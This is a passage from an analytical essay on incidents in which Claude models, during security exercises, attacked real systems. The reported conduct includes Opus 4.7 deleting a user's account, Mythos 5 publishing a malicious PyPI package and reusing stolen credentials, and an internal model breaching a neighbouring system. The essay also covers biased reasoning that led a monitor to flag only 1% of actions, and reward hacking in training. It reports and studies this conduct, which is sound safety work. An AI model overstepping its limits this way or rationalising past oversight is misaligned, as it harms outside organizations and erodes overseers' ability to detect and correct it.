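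The four incidents took place in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity to fail, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give a failure rate.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the runs. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and after failing to get the flag from that target, the model found the company's website. It recognized that the site was real and carried on. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

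Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

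The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model looked for the target elsewhere. It tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system that it thought was another competitor's target. Later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped.

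An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times during the run, but the command for doing so didn't work. It also broke into another organization's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information there.

These cases differ from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents exploited an unknown flaw to break out of isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents then coordinated an attack that lasted several days.

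### An operational failure or a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) On this account, the models did what the exercise asked but were mistaken about where they were. Their mistake was arguably reasonable, since they had been told explicitly that there was no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself.

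The September report withdraws much of this. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It attributes two faults to the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both.

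Both reports say that no model pursued a goal of its own outside the exercise and that the exercises should have been sealed. The September report adds that no model worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The reports differ on whether a well-behaved model would have done the same thing with the same information.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

If a false belief caused the attacks, clearer evidence should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen action, changed part of what the model had seen, and let the model continue many times. Another language model judged whether it went on with the attack each time.

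They did this for three of the four models, and the results differ:

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system is real | Goes ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the change |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system is on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stops in 0% of reruns, down from 5.5% |
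| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | Stops in 100% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record of a long-established business | Acts against the company in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Acts in about 23%, almost always by only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful note forbidding access | Acts in 0% |

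The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When there were signs that the system was real, its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often.

This seems to refute the July diagnosis, but the added signs may have changed the model's wording more than its belief. In a related test, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of reruns with the added signs and 10% without them, and the margins of error overlap. The model may therefore still have believed in the simulation and acted on that belief. This reading fits the fact that the plain statement stopped the uploads. Even with that statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

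The stronger evidence against July's account concerns how Mythos 5 formed its belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence but misread it while pursuing the flag.

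It also acknowledged less and less often that real systems might be affected, which is suspicious because seeing more of the real internet should have had the opposite effect. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

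The internal research model fits the false-belief account better, since it always stopped when its reasoning began with the truth. But the method is crude, because it puts the right conclusion directly into the model's reasoning. When Anthropic let the model re-examine the original evidence, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, also proved less reliable than it had looked. In reruns from the point where the model had recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the chances are closely linked, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

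Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Its mistake was about permission, which it had never checked. It said yes in 75% of its answers when asked whether it had authorization. But when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's working system, it always answered that it had none.

### Recreating the incident in a simulation

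Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only way to get the flag was to go outside the permitted area. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

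Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older than Mythos 5, had rates of 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady improvement in safety from one model to the next.

The absolute figures are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. The bigger problem is that these exercises were simulations. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as fake would do no harm in the world, but in the real incidents the models took real things to be fake or part of the exercise.

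A second set of tests used ordinary software and data tasks instead of hacking. A model couldn't complete these tasks without probing the boundary of its simulated environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results make it less likely that the incidents were only a side effect of telling models to act as hackers.

### A wrong goal, a false belief or missing limits

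The incidents resemble goal misgeneralization. In a sealed exercise, "get the flag" and "get the flag without harming outsiders" require the same actions, because there are no outsiders. An open internet connection makes the two goals require different actions, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The models remained highly competent after the change, and they pursued the flag in ways that harmed other people.

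But all three models that Anthropic resampled usually stopped when a message told them bluntly enough that the target was real or forbidden. A model that pursued only the flag would have continued. The internal research model also gave up in every rerun where it had a working way to abandon the task soon after its target shut down. The early Opus 4.6 kept trying to leave. These models had learned something about limits, so "flag-seeking without limits" describes them badly.

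A narrower version of the idea fits Mythos 5 better. Consider two rules that a model might follow:

- Carry on unless you are certain that you are harming something real.
- Stop unless you have good reason to think that everything you touch is part of the exercise.

In a sealed exercise, the model would carry on under either rule, so its record there can't show which one it follows. The rules lead to different behavior only when the exercise reaches real systems and the evidence of this is incomplete. Mythos 5 behaved as if it followed the first rule. It continued while admitting that the target might be real, and stopped when a message made this unmistakable. When researchers pressed it on why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it switched to claiming certainty that the target wasn't real in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

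In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that AI agents don't go rogue. If developers give software a fixed objective and don't specify what it may do, they should expect it to try every option. Desai thinks that calling agents rogue wrongly suggests that companies could have done little about them. Desai names the problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which an AI plays a game that threatens to start a real nuclear war.

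The Anthropic incidents are good evidence for Desai's view. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks that specifying this would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, sees the same pattern in the language models that tampered with a chess game when told to win, and in this year's attacks on real companies.

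However, a stated limit can lose its effect as a task goes on. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 record that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it saw, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. A run of more than 1,800 actions leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

Limits also require judgement. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, points out that an agent must understand when even a clear rule applies, and that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. In one of its examples, an agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking to move its own user up a waiting list. A rule against attacking real companies would have done little to restrain Mythos 5, which had already stated that rule and then convinced itself that nothing was real. A list of permitted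 machines is better because the model can follow it without having to decide what is real.

Another incident makes the false-belief account less convincing as a general explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so mistakenly telling it that it was isolated could not have been the cause.

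The internal research model's false belief that it was in an exercise explains much of its behaviour, though the model helped create that belief. Opus 4.7 best supports Desai's argument, because it responded strongly to stated limits and hardly at all to evidence that its environment was real. Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the three, because its behaviour looks most like a learned disposition that went unnoticed because sealed exercises never exposed it.

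### What training may have contributed

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but it did find a plausible contributor. Many of Claude's reinforcement learning environments are simulations, so "this is only a simulation" is usually true during that training. In one training task, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own and used a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Some tasks had faults that made the intended solution impossible, and the model then tried workarounds such as guessing passwords.

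In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 behaved badly and excused the behaviour in this way. These excuses became rarer as training went on, though they should have become more common if training had rewarded them. Milder kinds of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of episodes and did not increase either. This is some evidence against a faulty reward as the direct cause. Anthropic still suspects that reward hacking in flawed environments explains much of why some models are more willing than others to cross boundaries.

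The best evidence about training comes from a remedy that Anthropic considered and dropped. It had built a few environments in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Like CoinRun levels with a moved coin, these environments separate two kinds of behaviour that ordinary tasks don't distinguish. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

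In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it on a wider set of these environments. This reduced biased reasoning but didn't eliminate it. The average severity score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released version, which had started from the same point, scored about 4.1.

### How the failures escaped notice

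Someone has to notice what an agent did before they can correct it. Nobody discovered the January incident until August. When Anthropic published its first report, it knew of three affected organizations and had reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe because none of its security exercises had both given mixed signs about whether the environment was real and lacked a permitted solution.

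Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to detect it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about half of them when that reasoning was removed.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The evidence for both diagnoses therefore still comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

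An outside investigation could do more than reread the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks is necessary, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure how behaviour changes. These would be the most direct way to find out whether Mythos 5 learned its habit from simulated environments.

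### How far the comparison with game agents goes

AlphaZero learned one game from scratch and then played that game. Claude models learn from human writing and many kinds of tasks, and these exercises tested finished or nearly finished models rather than training them. There was therefore no single training game for the models to leave when the internet connection opened. Human writing also gave them knowledge that no game agent has, such as what a real company is and why attacking one is wrong. In that respect, their failure is more troubling than that of the CoinRun agent, which could not know that its designers cared about the coin and not the wall.

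The models' operators had also wrongly told them that the network was sealed, and a person hired for a security exercise might believe that too, at least at first. No one gave the mouse in the maze experiments false information about the cheese, so it would be unfair to count everything that went wrong here as evidence about learned goals.

AlphaZero's game and the security exercises were also closed for different reasons. AlphaZero's program can only choose legal moves, and that would still be true if its computer were connected to the internet. The security exercises gave models general tools for operating computers, so only the network setup kept the exercises closed.
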